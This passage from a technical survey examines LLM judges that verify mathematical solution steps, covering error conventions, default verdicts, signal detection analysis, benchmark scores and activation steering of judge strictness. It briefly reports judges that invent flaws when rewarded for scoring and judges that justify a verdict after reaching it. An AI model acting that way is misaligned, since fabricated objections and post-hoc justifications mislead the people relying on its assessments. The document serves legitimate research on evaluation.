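The original can also penalize a solver for fixing a mistake, because it treats a step as incorrect if it isn't logically consistent with "all previous steps". Suppose the solver silently corrects the price and writes step 3 as 60 × 1.10 = $66. This contradicts step 2, so a judge that applies the rule literally would mark the correction as an error. Barkallah and colleagues avoid the problem in another of their prompts by asking for consistency with all previous *correct* steps.

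That prompt is for a "calibrator", a model that turns the block verifier's objections into marks for the original steps. Their method combines two of the conventions. The block verifier assumes the results that a lemma relies on and judges only the lemma's own proof. The calibrator then marks any step that depends on an error as incorrect. When they had the calibrator copy the objections to the original steps without judging them, the method did worse than a plain judge with the Hard2Verify prompt. But the calibrator normally also discards false alarms and adds errors that the block verifier missed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the carried-error rule.

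The judge needs enough context under either convention. Given only the problem and "50 × 1.10 = $55", it can't determine whether the $50 is an inherited mistake. Barkallah and colleagues found that a judge shown single steps without the rest of the solution did worse than one shown the whole solution. This is partly inevitable, because the test's labels count inherited errors as wrong.

The choice can also change a study's headline figure. Xie and colleagues report that 1,622 of 3,252 steps (49.9%) in solutions with wrong final answers were correct. The step-level prompt they print describes the previous steps as "assumed correct for this evaluation". If they used it for this count, as seems likely, many of the 1,622 could be steps like our step 3, and the Hard2Verify rule would give a lower figure. The count also includes 18 solutions with a wrong answer but no step judged faulty. In those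 cases the judge probably missed an error or the solver never finished, since a completed solution with only correct steps should reach the right answer.

The choice matters less when the judge gives one verdict on the whole solution. Guo and colleagues call a solution correct only if every step is correct, so the jacket solution fails however step 3 is marked. The carried-error rule helps only if the judge misses the subtraction error at first and notices it when the $50 comes up again.

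### Leaps in the argument

*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) limits what a solver may leave out by requiring every step to follow from the problem, an earlier step or a standard mathematical fact. This rule is meant to catch solutions that reach the right answer by luck. The judge still has to decide which facts count as standard.

The block verifier sorts the faults it finds into three classes:

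- A genuine gap needs a substantial new argument.
- An acceptable elision skips something true that an expert would find obvious.
- A local repair replaces a bad justification with a small amount of work.

All three come with the verdict "incorrect", even the acceptable elision. The calibrator must then overlook routine algebra and harmless brevity, but not an unjustified claim on which the proof depends. This lets Barkallah and colleagues look for faults strictly without deducting marks for every omission.

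In one of their examples, from an olympiad proof, a lemma showed that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. The next lemma's proof used this as if all nonzero members of S had the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second, so the inference fails. The block verifier found the error by comparing what the earlier lemma had proved with what the new proof assumed.

ParaStepVerifier's prompt names several kinds of bad reasoning, including guessing, circular reasoning and unsystematic trial and error. Guo and colleagues attribute 34.1% of the flawed solutions in their dataset to guessing. In one problem, the solver had to find all non-negative integers m and n with (2ⁿ − 1)(3ⁿ − 1) = m². The solver tried small values of n, found that only n = 0 worked, and concluded that there were no other solutions. The answer was right, but testing a few values of n doesn't rule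 out the rest.

With unfinished work, the same rule could lead a judge to reject a solution too early. Testing n = 0 to 6 is a sensible way to start, and the results are all true. The solver errs when drawing a general conclusion from them, but a judge looking for "trial and error" might object to the calculations before then. PARSE's science mode explicitly allows exploratory reasoning, and a prompt for checking proof prefixes would need a similar allowance.

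### Labels between right and wrong

A judge could also have a label for steps that are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. *Let's Verify Step by Step* produced PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human labels on mathematical steps. Its "neutral" label covered subtly misleading steps as well as those that made no progress, which let the researchers postpone deciding how to treat ambiguous steps. When they used the model trained on these labels to choose among solutions, they counted "neutral" as positive. Counting it as negative changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

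That is reassuring for choosing among many finished solutions, but it doesn't show that the difference is harmless in a search, where a program could keep extending a solution that makes no progress. Khalifa and colleagues used PRM800K labels to select training examples for ThinkPRM, but its judge can output only "correct" or "incorrect".

*Tree of Thoughts* uses its middle label, "maybe", differently, for a state that may or may not lead to 24, whatever the quality of the arithmetic so far. The judge tries a few continuations before choosing a label. The program samples this judgment three times for each state and keeps the best five states at every stage. An uncertain state can therefore be kept if the alternatives look no better, whereas a judge with two labels would have to accept or reject it.

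The extra label doesn't prevent confident mistakes. In the same paper's crossword experiments, GPT-4 mistook "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda". If the judge calls a correct partial grid "impossible" because of a mistake like this, the program abandons the grid.

Finer scales also have problems. Petrov and colleagues first had a judge rate proofs on a numerical scale for simplicity and amount of calculation. It agreed with human annotators 16 to 19 percentage points less often than a judge that compared two proofs directly. This is only indirect evidence against using detailed scales for partial solutions, because they were measuring style, not correctness. They also found it hard to write a scale that covered the edge cases.

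### Rubrics written for one problem

General rules can't list the traps in a particular problem, such as the five days in the custodian problem. Xie and colleagues instead have GPT-5 solve each problem several times, sort the attempts by whether the final answer is right, and write a checklist from the contrast. They did this for about 16,000 problems. A checklist has at most eight lines, with these kinds of item:

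- SUGGEST items describe key steps of the solution.
- PITFALL items describe common mistakes.
- BONUS items describe especially clever approaches.
- An ANSWER item gives the correct final result.

For each item, the judge decides whether the item applies and gives the number of the most relevant step. The number is 0 if the item concerns the whole solution and −1 if no step is relevant. The SUGGEST items share 0.8 points, the BONUS items share 1 point, and the PITFALL items share a penalty of 1 point.

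A checklist for the custodian problem might turn the earlier four-mark scheme into four SUGGEST items and add one PITFALL item for using a single working day. Each SUGGEST item is worth 0.8 ÷ 4 = 0.2 points. The two-line prefix earns 0.4 and loses nothing for being unfinished. The draft that ends in 250% earns the same 0.4 but falls into the trap, so its total is −0.6. (In training, Xie and colleagues don't use these totals directly. They compare the points for each step number across several attempts at the same problem.)

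The paper uses the method on whole solutions, and the custodian example only shows how it could work on prefixes. Grading prefixes would require dropping the ANSWER item, which an unfinished solution can't satisfy, and adding a rule for carried errors. A SUGGEST item applies if the student "correctly performed that reasoning step", which doesn't settle whether a step counts as correct when it applies the right method to a wrong number from an earlier step.

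Gemini-3-Flash judged 98.0% of 51,583 checklist items valid, and two of the researchers agreed with it on 92% of a 100-item sample. But an item can be valid without being necessary. Among solutions with correct answers, the judge found only 74.2% of the SUGGEST items satisfied. Some solvers may have skipped steps or taken another route, and the judge may have missed some steps that were there. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that checklists written by one model may neglect valid alternatives. A prefix that takes an unusual route could therefore earn nothing even if it contains no mistake.

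### Reasoning before the verdict

Most of the prompts in the table ask for reasons first. Language models write from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the verdict can't influence it. The order matters even within a structured reply. SciAgentGym's judge writes its rationale, then a yes or no for each requirement, and finally the score. Xie and colleagues' judge gives its verdict on an item before the step number, so in its visible reply it decides that the student fell into a trap before locating the trap. (Their judge, GPT-OSS-20B, can also reason before it starts this reply.)

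Having a judge reason before it gives a verdict can cause practical problems. When Khalifa and colleagues used ordinary reasoning models as judges, some tried to solve the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution. Others repeated themselves until they ran out of space, without reaching a verdict. With one 14-billion-parameter model, accurate critiques were mostly under 3,000 tokens, while inaccurate ones were especially common at around 7,000 to 8,000. PARSE avoids these failures by having the judge answer in one word.

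ThinkPRM combines a written critique with a confidence score. The judge writes a critique of up to 8,192 tokens, and the program then adds the question "Is the solution correct?" The score is the probability the judge assigns to "yes", divided by its total probability for "yes" and "no". PARSE calculates its score the same way, but its judge doesn't write a critique first.

Those reasons may not have decided the verdict. In the failures that Zhou and colleagues examined, the judge, Qwen3-8B, often seemed to reach a conclusion first and then justify it. One solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59. The judge went over the problem's story again and accepted the result without redoing the arithmetic.

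They tested this idea on faulty solutions that the judge sometimes accepted and sometimes rejected at the right step. For each outcome, they averaged the model's internal activations at the blank line just before it discussed the faulty step. Adding the difference between the two averages to the activations made the judge stricter. At least part of the tendency to accept or reject is therefore present before the judge begins to critique a step, which makes a written explanation weaker evidence of careful checking than it looks. The critique may still help, and the judge has already written about the earlier steps by that point.

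### When the judge is unsure

None of the prompts in the table has a general tie-breaker like PARSE's, but small differences in wording can have a similar effect. Under the ProcessBench prompt, the judge names a paragraph if it identifies an error and otherwise returns −1, so a step that it can neither confirm nor fault should pass. Under the adapted Hard2Verify prompt, the judge returns −1 only "if ALL paragraphs are correct". The same step then fits neither answer, because the judge hasn't found an error but can't confirm that every paragraph is correct.

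A judge without a rule for doubtful cases may decide them in odd ways. Khalifa and colleagues print one critique in which the judge calls a step "hand-wavy", flags possible gaps in the justification, and notes that the solution seems to reach the correct answer. Its verdict is "yes, but with some reservations". The solution was wrong, but the program that reads the verdict extracts only the "yes".

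Researchers can also favor one verdict without writing a tie-breaker. Zhou and colleagues tested a version of the ProcessBench prompt with an instruction to be "as critical as possible", which calls for more objections in general, not just in doubtful cases. Barkallah and colleagues run their judge several times and flag a step if any run flags it. A step on which the runs disagree is therefore "incorrect" by default, though the prompt contains no such rule.

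## What a default verdict does to the two kinds of error

When the judge is in doubt, PARSE defaults to "Correct" in its prompt for prefixes and to "Incorrect" in its general rules for complete answers. The better default depends on how likely the work is to be right and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### When to accept

Let p be the probability that a piece of work is correct, A the cost of a false acceptance and R the cost of a false rejection. Right verdicts cost nothing. Accepting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)A. Rejecting is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is pR. Accepting is cheaper when (1 − p)A < pR, which rearranges to

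p > A/(A + R).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* treats such decisions, in which the two errors carry different penalties, in general form.

Suppose a judge puts p at 70%. In a tutoring program, a false alarm about a student's half-finished algebra might do three times as much harm as a missed slip, which the student may still find. Then A = 1, R = 3 and the threshold is 25%, so the program should accept the work. For a proof that nobody else will check before publication, A might be 9 and R 1. The threshold is then 90%, so the proof should be rejected.

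Rubrics rarely specify how serious each kind of error is. Instead, they use a tie-breaker. "Correct unless there is a definite error" sets a low threshold for accepting a solution, while "Incorrect if in doubt" sets a high one. Neither rule gives a number, so the judge still has to decide how much doubt is enough to reject a solution.

### Early and late prefixes

Suppose each chunk of a solution has a 3% chance of introducing the first error. One chunk is then sound 97% of the time, but all 25 chunks of a longer solution are sound only about 47% of the time (0.97²⁵). Ye and colleagues note that under a constant error rate, the position of the first error follows a geometric distribution, so the chance that it falls in chunk k is 0.97ᵏ⁻¹ × 0.03.

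In the paper's data, about 89% of the labelled steps were correct, but about 86% of the solutions contained an error. The labels stop at the first error, so the 129 faulty steps should come from 129 different solutions, out of about 150.

This affects how a judge should act on a suspicion. Suppose it notices a feature ten times as common in faulty work as in sound work. For the first chunk, the odds of soundness start at 97 to 3 and fall to about 3 to 1, so the chunk is still 76% likely to be sound. For all 25 chunks together, the same evidence leaves an 8% chance that the work is sound. If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, the judge should accept the first chunk and reject the full 25. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) show that base rates and the harm from each error affect this kind of decision only through a single ratio. A larger share of correct work therefore has the same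 effect as greater harm from false rejection.

This argument is weaker for PARSE, which judges prefixes mainly after the complete draft has failed. If every failed draft has an error somewhere in its 25 chunks, the first chunk is sound 94% of the time, but the first 12 are all sound only 43% of the time, compared with 69% without that condition. A default toward "Correct" then suits early prefixes much better than late ones. But Yao and colleagues report that most errors come late in a draft, which would make early prefixes more likely to be sound than a constant error rate implies.

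The consequences of errors in PARSE don't obviously favour acceptance either. A false rejection only wastes time, whereas a false acceptance can produce a wrong answer, since PARSE returns the large model's continuation without judging it again. The large model may correct the error as it continues, but PARSE doesn't ensure that it does.

### How errors add up over many prefixes

A better argument for leniency is that the judge gives many verdicts. Suppose it wrongly rejects 2% of sound prefixes and checks 25 of them, which cover only 1,000 tokens at PARSE's spacing. If the verdicts are independent, the chance of at least one false rejection is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%.

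The judge's verdicts on the prefixes of a solution are unlikely to be independent, because each prefix contains all the earlier ones. An odd phrase in the first chunk could cause a false rejection at each of the 25 prefixes. Suppose 4% of sound solutions open with such a phrase, the judge rejects half the prefixes of those solutions, and it never rejects other sound work. The false rejection rate per prefix is still 2%, but only about 4% of sound solutions are falsely rejected at least once. That figure would be 2% if the verdicts were perfectly correlated, and 50% if no solution were falsely rejected more than once. The rate per prefix is the same in all three cases, so a tester has to track false rejections across whole solutions.

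*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents with a judge that scored their work after each action. On one set of questions, stopping a run whenever its score fell below 0.4 was meant to stop at most 40% of the runs that would have succeeded, but it stopped 60% of them. Repeated scoring may not be the only cause, since the scores could have been too low to begin with. Setting the threshold from the worst score in each successful run, which accounts for correlation between scores, cut that figure to 12% but also reduced the share of failing runs caught from 84% to 36%. A statistic based on the whole sequence of scores did better, stopping 31% of the successful runs and 78% of the failing ones.

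False acceptances can add up instead, depending on how a program combines the verdicts. In their main description, Yao and colleagues keep the longest accepted prefix, even if the judge rejected a shorter one. One false rejection in the middle then does little harm, but a faulty draft gets several chances to pass. If the error is in chunk 15 of 25, 11 prefixes contain it. With a 5% false acceptance rate and independent verdicts, the judge accepts at least one of them 43% of the time. But their detailed algorithm stops at the first rejection, so false rejections do more harm there.

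### Strictness and the ability to discriminate

Signal detection theory separates a judge's strictness from its ability to tell sound work from faulty work. In the model, the judge gives each piece of work a suspicion score and rejects anything above a threshold. The scores of sound work form one bell curve, and those of faulty work form another with a higher centre. The judge's sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. The criterion, c, measures strictness by the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the centres.

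*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to a model's decisions about when to act, gives the standard formulas. Let H be the share of faulty work that the judge rejects and F the share of sound work that it rejects. If z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

A positive c means that the judge is reluctant to reject. The imaginary judge from the first section rejected 24 of 40 faulty solutions and 6 of 60 sound ones. Its d′ is 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53, and its c is 0.51. In the table, d′ is fixed and only the threshold changes. The last two columns give the weighted total of errors when one kind of error has a weight of 5 and the other has a weight of 1.

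| Threshold | False rejections (of 60) | False acceptances (of 40) | Cost if false acceptances cost 5 | Cost if false rejections cost 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very lenient (c = 1.29) | 1 | 28 | 141 | 33 |
| Original (c = 0.51) | 6 | 16 | 86 | 46 |
| Neutral (c = 0) | 13 | 9 | 58 | 74 |
| Strict (c = −0.24) | 18 | 6 | 48 | 96 |

A default toward "Correct" moves the judge up the table, and one toward "Incorrect" moves it down. Neither reduces both kinds of error. Reducing both requires a larger d′. With d′ = 2.5, for example, a judge that made the same 6 false rejections would make about 4 false acceptances instead of 16.

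Real judges can shift in this way without anyone changing their instructions. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Some recommendations came with no account of how they had been checked, while others came with accounts of varying detail, up to a long one claiming that every requirement had been verified. As the accounts grew more elaborate, accuracy fell from 80% to 70% because false rejections rose from 39% to 60%. The judges still caught at least 99% of the errors, and d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.68 while c moved from −0.94 to −1.58. However, d′ is hard to estimate precisely when detection is so close to 100%. The judges were also checking finished recommendations with fairly obvious errors, so the result may not carry over to partial solutions.

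Chen and colleagues also calculated that the extra strictness is worthwhile only if a false acceptance is at least 15 times as harmful as a false rejection. In 1,000 recommendations, half of them faulty, going from no account to a detailed one prevented 7 false acceptances and added 105 false rejections.

A change meant to affect only a judge's strictness may also affect its sensitivity (d′). Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested whether temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, would move only the criterion. Over 168,000 trials with three models, it also changed sensitivity. A default verdict might likewise change what a judge looks for, so its effect on d′ needs measuring. If it only shifts all the judge's probabilities in one direction, a program with a numerical confidence threshold can cancel the shift by adjusting that threshold.

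### The demand for a concrete error

By requiring a concrete error, PARSE's mathematics mode should filter out vague suspicion, which can cause many false rejections. After Chen and colleagues labelled each review with its restaurant, about half of the remaining false rejections came from judges that had found no error but treated a requirement as failed because no review confirmed it.

However, a judge can name an error that doesn't exist. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, read the objections behind 20 apparent false rejections by Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small model, and classed 18 as nonsense. Training can encourage this. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) explains that a judge rewarded only for giving a flawed proof the right score can invent the flaws, and it adds a second judge to check whether the named flaws exist and justify the score.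 PARSE gives only one-word verdicts, so a second judge would have no named flaws to check.

The demand can also let real faults through if the judge looks only for false statements. Pandit and colleagues found that a fairly strong judge, Seed-OSS-36B, accepted a proof by cases that left out a case. It also accepted a claim that two polynomials were identical when the solver had shown only that they were equal at one point. For example, x² and 2x are equal at x = 2, but they are different polynomials. Their prompt didn't demand a concrete error, so these examples show which faults are easy to miss, not the effect of the demand. Doomed approaches, like the earlier search through every route between 50 cities, are even harder to catch because they may contain no wrong lines.

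In unfinished work, a missing case, like the untested values of n in the previous section, becomes a fault only when the solver draws a general conclusion without it. A rubric could therefore still require the judge to name a fault, but accept either a false statement or a conclusion that the visible lines don't support, along with what is missing. The judge in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) does something similar with finished proofs: it must sort the faults it finds into critical errors and justification gaps, and explain each one. An approach that can't succeed would still need its own rule, because it may contain neither a false statement nor an unsupported conclusion.

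### When to reject in doubt

The opposite default makes sense when the judge is the last check. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the mathematics testing platform MathArena, includes a prompt under which the judge may mark a solution correct only if every step is rigorously justified, and must not fill gaps itself. The olympiad pipeline accepts a solution only after it passes five checks in a row, because missing a fault at that point has serious consequences.

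Repeating a check catches more errors because an error goes undetected only if every check misses it. If each check misses an error 30% of the time, five independent checks all miss it 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, of the time. But if each check wrongly rejects 5% of sound solutions, at least one of the five rejects a given sound solution about 23% of the time. Both effects are smaller when the checks' mistakes are correlated.

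Huang and colleagues tested this policy on 1,000 olympiad-level solutions. GPT-5-mini checked each solution as a whole, then in halves, then in quarters, and rejected it if any check found an error. It accepted 85.0% of correct solutions, down from 91.7% with a single check. Balanced F1 rose from 0.768 to 0.833, which implies that it rejected about 82% of faulty solutions, up from about 66%.

Most of that gain seems to come from strictness. GPT-5-mini had been too lenient for a measure that weights both errors equally, and the stricter policy corrected this. Under the bell-curve model, d′ rises only from about 1.8 to 1.9, while c falls from 0.49 to 0.07. Moving the original judge to a neutral threshold without improving its discrimination would have given a Balanced F1 of about 0.82.

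The policy suits strong judges better than weak ones. In the same hand review of apparent false rejections, 10 of GPT-5-mini's 20 identified critical errors that the human markers had missed, 6 concerned minor errors, and only 4 were nonsense. The benchmark therefore overstates how often strictness leads such a judge to reject good solutions. Qwen3-30B-A3B raised 18 nonsense objections, so wrongful rejection is a real problem with that judge.

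### A third answer

A judge could also answer "unsure" and pass the work to a person or a stronger model. Let U be the penalty for doing so. The judge should accept when (1 − p)A is below U, which means p > 1 − U/A, and reject when pR is below U, which means p < U/R. Between these values, "unsure" has the lowest expected penalty. In the earlier proof example, where A = 9 and R = 1, a judge with U = 0.5 should accept when p is above about 94%, reject when it is below 50%, and refer everything in between. If U is more than AR/(A + R), which is 0.9 here, "unsure" is never worth using.

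Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, traces this idea to Chow's 1957 rule for character recognition and tests whether judges use such an answer when it is available. Four models checked claims against evidence and could answer that the evidence conflicted. On 150 claims labelled that way, they chose a side 21% to 48% of the time, even though the prompt explained the label in detail and gave three examples of it. In a separate conversation, two of the models recognized the conflict in about two thirds of the cases where they had chosen a side. Judges grading partial solutions might also fail to use an "unsure" option in their rubric.

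A program can instead decide which of the judge's verdicts are too uncertain to use. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human-labelled examples to set an uncertainty limit that keeps the rate of wrong verdicts below a chosen level. Above the limit, the judge searches the web for evidence and abstains if it is still uncertain. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a cheap judge compared pairs of finished answers and sent uncertain cases to GPT-6. It sent 31% of 1,610 pairs, and the combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. On a harder test of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, the cheap judge sent 65% of pairs to GPT-6.

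Setting aside uncertain verdicts works only if the judge is less confident when it is wrong. One of the models that Chen and colleagues tested reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected work and 94.9 when it rightly accepted it. For individual steps in mathematics, Ye and colleagues sampled ten critiques of each step and measured how much the verdicts varied. Given one right and one wrong verdict, the wrong one had the higher measured uncertainty 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Setting aside the most uncertain verdicts should therefore remove some mistakes but leave many.

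When the work is unfinished, an "unsure" verdict can also mean waiting for more text. A prefix that ends in the middle of an equation may be impossible to judge, while one that ends 40 tokens later is easy. Waiting is easy if the program already has the whole draft, as PARSE usually does, but it won't help a judge that can't determine whether the theorem in the first line is true.

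## Tests against human-marked steps in mathematics

Comparing an LLM judge's marks with experts' marks on the same work shows how often the judge makes each kind of error. In mathematics, most of this evidence comes from ProcessBench and Hard2Verify, two sets of model-written solutions marked by experts.

### How the experts marked the solutions

| | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Grade-school to olympiad level, from four existing test sets | 80 contest problems made public in 2024 or 2025 |
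| Solutions | 3,400, by 12 open-weight models | 200, by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Share with an error | 65% | 79% |
| Markers | Experts at doctoral level | 52 people, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field |
| Procedure | Three to five experts per solution | One round of marking, three of review |
| What they marked | The first error | Every step |

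ProcessBench takes its problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (mostly olympiad problems). Zheng and colleagues told the experts to look for wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts and missing conditions or justifications, and to use their own judgment beyond that. The experts hesitated when they didn't know how to solve a problem, so they also received reference solutions, which the judges don't get.

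Zheng and colleagues had three experts mark each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and, if needed, a fifth joined them until three gave the same answer. Solutions on which no three experts agreed were thrown out, and the whole process discarded about 30% of solutions. Among those kept, the first three experts had agreed on only 47.8% of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 95.9% of the faultless grade-school solutions. Counting the discarded solutions as well, the first three experts agreed less than half the time.

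These figures also give a rough idea of how a single expert would score. A solution that needed four experts had one dissenter, and one that needed five had two. On faulty Omni-MATH solutions, a randomly chosen expert therefore matched the final label about 83% of the time (0.478 + 0.256 × 0.75 + 0.266 × 0.6). On faultless ones the rate was about 94%, which gives an F1 of about 88. A judge that scores in the high 80s on these problems therefore matches the labels about as well as a single expert. This estimate overstates how well the experts would score, because their own votes decided the labels and the most disputed solutions were removed.

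For Hard2Verify, marking a solution took 90 minutes on average and reviewing it took another 63. In proofs, the instructions require the marker to check that an argument carries over when a solver writes that the second case is similar to the first, and that a theorem's conditions hold when a solver uses it. When a proof leaves out a whole case, there is no faulty line to mark, so the marker rejects the last step, where the solver claims to have finished.

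Pandit and colleagues don't publish an agreement rate for their labels. They let the markers use language models as aids, which could bias the labels towards errors that models notice. The set also has only 42 error-free solutions, which is a small sample for measuring false rejections.

On both sets, a judge asked to find the first error gets credit for a faulty solution only if it identifies the right step. Hard2Verify also has a task in which the judge gives a verdict on every step. The scores below are F1, the harmonic mean of the acceptance and detection rates.

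### Scores of strong models

OpenAI's o1-mini was the best judge in the original ProcessBench tests in 2024, averaging 87.9 against GPT-4o's 61.9. On Omni-MATH alone it scored 82.4, not far below the estimate for a single expert. ProcessBench therefore has little room left to separate strong judges, though it is still useful for weaker ones and for trained step scorers. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) left ProcessBench out of their tests in *Reasoning Jury* because its solutions are much shorter than the reasoning they wanted to judge.

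Hard2Verify separates models much better. These are some of the 2025 results from Pandit and colleagues:

| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps detected | F1, every step | F1, first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 60.4 | 39.3 |
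| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 24.7 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 18.4 | 2.5 |

Wang and colleagues repeated the every-step test with GPT-5.4 and the same prompt, and got 85.3, about the same as GPT-5. With a longer prompt of their own, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 71.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5. The 95% margins of error are about 3 points for GPT-5.4 and 3 to 7 for the others. Stronger models have appeared since these tests.

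Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 14 points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro, more likely because of the new prompt than because it is worse at this task. Under the new prompt, the judge has to rate how specific each of its objections is, from 1 to 5, and drop any that scores below 4. This filter removes vague complaints, but it can also remove real errors that the judge can't describe precisely. The results for Opus 4.6 fit this explanation, since 81.7% of the steps it flagged were wrong but it found only 62.5% of the wrong steps. So do those for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which scored 74.6 with the original prompt and about 69 in the best of three runs with the new one.

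Wang and colleagues compared the two prompts directly only on GPT-5.4, which lost little, so this isn't proof. But it is a reason not to compare scores from different prompts, and to be wary of rubrics like PARSE's mathematics mode, which also lets a judge reject only for a concrete error.

### Telling a judge to be more critical

Zhou and colleagues compared prompts more directly. On ProcessBench, they extended the standard prompt to tell the judge to be "as critical as possible" and to check each paragraph by verification, recalculation or reflection. The overall F1 of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, rose from 65.9 to 69.9. The even smaller Qwen3-1.7B went from 20.9 to 25.1.

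The two gains are quite different underneath. This table gives the detection rate first and the acceptance rate second:

| Problems | Qwen3-8B, standard | Qwen3-8B, critical | Qwen3-1.7B, standard | Qwen3-1.7B, critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 54.6 / 96.4 | 58.5 / 94.3 | 17.9 / 96.4 | 22.2 / 76.7 |
| MATH | 58.4 / 83.0 | 66.8 / 85.0 | 14.5 / 84.2 | 18.0 / 58.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 54.0 / 76.1 | 58.4 / 77.9 | 7.7 / 78.8 | 13.3 / 49.6 |
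| Omni-MATH | 53.8 / 73.4 | 58.6 / 75.5 | 8.0 / 82.6 | 10.4 / 57.3 |

On three of the four sets, Qwen3-8B found more errors and also accepted more correct solutions. Extra strictness alone can't make a judge accept more correct solutions, so it must have got better at telling right from wrong. The demand for recalculation is the obvious candidate, and the judge used about 27% more computing power with the new prompt. But the two additions were made at the same time, and nobody has tested them separately.

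Qwen3-1.7B mostly became harsher with the critical prompt. On GSM8K, it correctly located 9 more errors among 207 faulty solutions but rejected 38 more of the 193 correct ones. The mean of its accuracy rates on the two groups fell from 57% to 49%. Its F1 still rose, from 30.2 to 34.5, because the harmonic mean puts most of its weight on the lower rate. Selecting a prompt by F1 would therefore have favored the critical one, even though the model rejected about a quarter of correct solutions with it.

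The trade-off looks somewhat worse than it is because the judge must name the right step. If the harsher judge rejects a faulty solution but identifies a correct step as the error, the score counts this as a miss. That rejection would still be useful in a program that only has to detect whether a draft contains an error.

The critical prompt did not improve Qwen3-8B on Hard2Verify, where the model this time reasoned at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues therefore used another prompt, adapted from the Hard2Verify paper, that gives the judge the role of a "strict, reliable math grader" and lists what counts as an incorrect paragraph. Error detection rose from 12.8% to 18.0%, and acceptance of correct solutions fell from 94.0% to 78.6%. In a set of 158 faulty and 42 correct solutions, the judge found about eight more errors and rejected six or seven more correct solutions.

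They don't explain why the first prompt failed. Perhaps recalculation helps with arithmetic and algebra slips, which are common in ProcessBench, while many errors in olympiad proofs are unsupported claims. Redoing a calculation won't reveal that a proof has skipped a case.

The best form for a judge's answer depends on the model. A judge can name the first faulty step directly, or it can give a verdict on every step and let a program pick out the first "no". Pandit and colleagues tried both. Switching to verdicts on every step raised F1 on the first error from 52.5 to 62.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 69.7 to 75.7 for GPT-5, but lowered it from 45.2 to 33.6 for Seed-OSS-36B. They advise testing both forms on the judge that will be used.

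### Changing strictness inside the model

Zhou and colleagues also changed a judge's strictness without changing its instructions, in the activation experiment mentioned earlier. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token. The judge, Qwen3-8B, writes its critique in paragraphs, roughly one for each step of the solution, and the researchers altered its activations at the blank lines between paragraphs.

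They built a "strict" direction in four stages:

1. They took 500 faulty solutions from a large training set with automatic step labels and had the judge critique each one 16 times.
2. They kept the solutions on which at least one critique accepted everything and at least one named the right step.
3. In each of these critiques, they found the paragraph about the faulty step, using its number and words such as "correct" or "mistake", and recorded the activations at the blank line just before it.
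4. They averaged the activations from the critiques that caught the error, averaged those from the critiques that missed it, and subtracted the second average from the first.

The "lenient" direction came from 500 correct solutions in the same way. It is the average before correct acceptances minus the average before false rejections.

To use a direction d, they added it to the activations h at every blank line in a new critique, then scaled the result back to its original length:

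h′ = ‖h‖ × (h + αd) / ‖h + αd‖

Here α sets the strength of the push. The tests covered five strengths at every fourth layer of the 36-layer network, using the MATH problems in ProcessBench. The effect was strongest around layer 22. At the best setting, the judge accepted 33.3% fewer faulty solutions with the strict direction and rejected 56.5% fewer correct solutions with the lenient direction. The best setting was chosen on the same problems, so these figures are probably a little high.

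The strict push changed the judge's critiques as well as its verdicts. With the push, the judge redid the sum it had skipped in the earlier x + 44 example and got x + 59. In another solution, it had repeated the equation a⁴ − 152a² + 196 = 0 without checking it. With the push, it did the expansion and found that the middle coefficient should be 197. The push seems to make the judge do some of the checking described in the critical prompt's instructions.

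Pushing every critique towards strictness caught more errors but rejected more correct solutions, and pushing towards leniency did the reverse. This is the same trade-off as in the previous section, but here the threshold was moved from inside the model.

Their remedy was to push selectively. A small extra network uses the judge's activations for the problem and solution to estimate the chance that the solution is correct. For Qwen3-8B on ProcessBench, the program pushes the judge to be stricter if the estimate is 0.5 or below, more lenient if it is 0.7 or above, and not at all if it is in between. The program also skips blank lines where the activations already point in the chosen direction.

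| Judge and test | Method | Detection | Acceptance | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, GSM8K | Critical prompt | 22.2% | 76.7% | 34.5 |
| | With selective steering | 27.1% | 83.4% | 40.9 |
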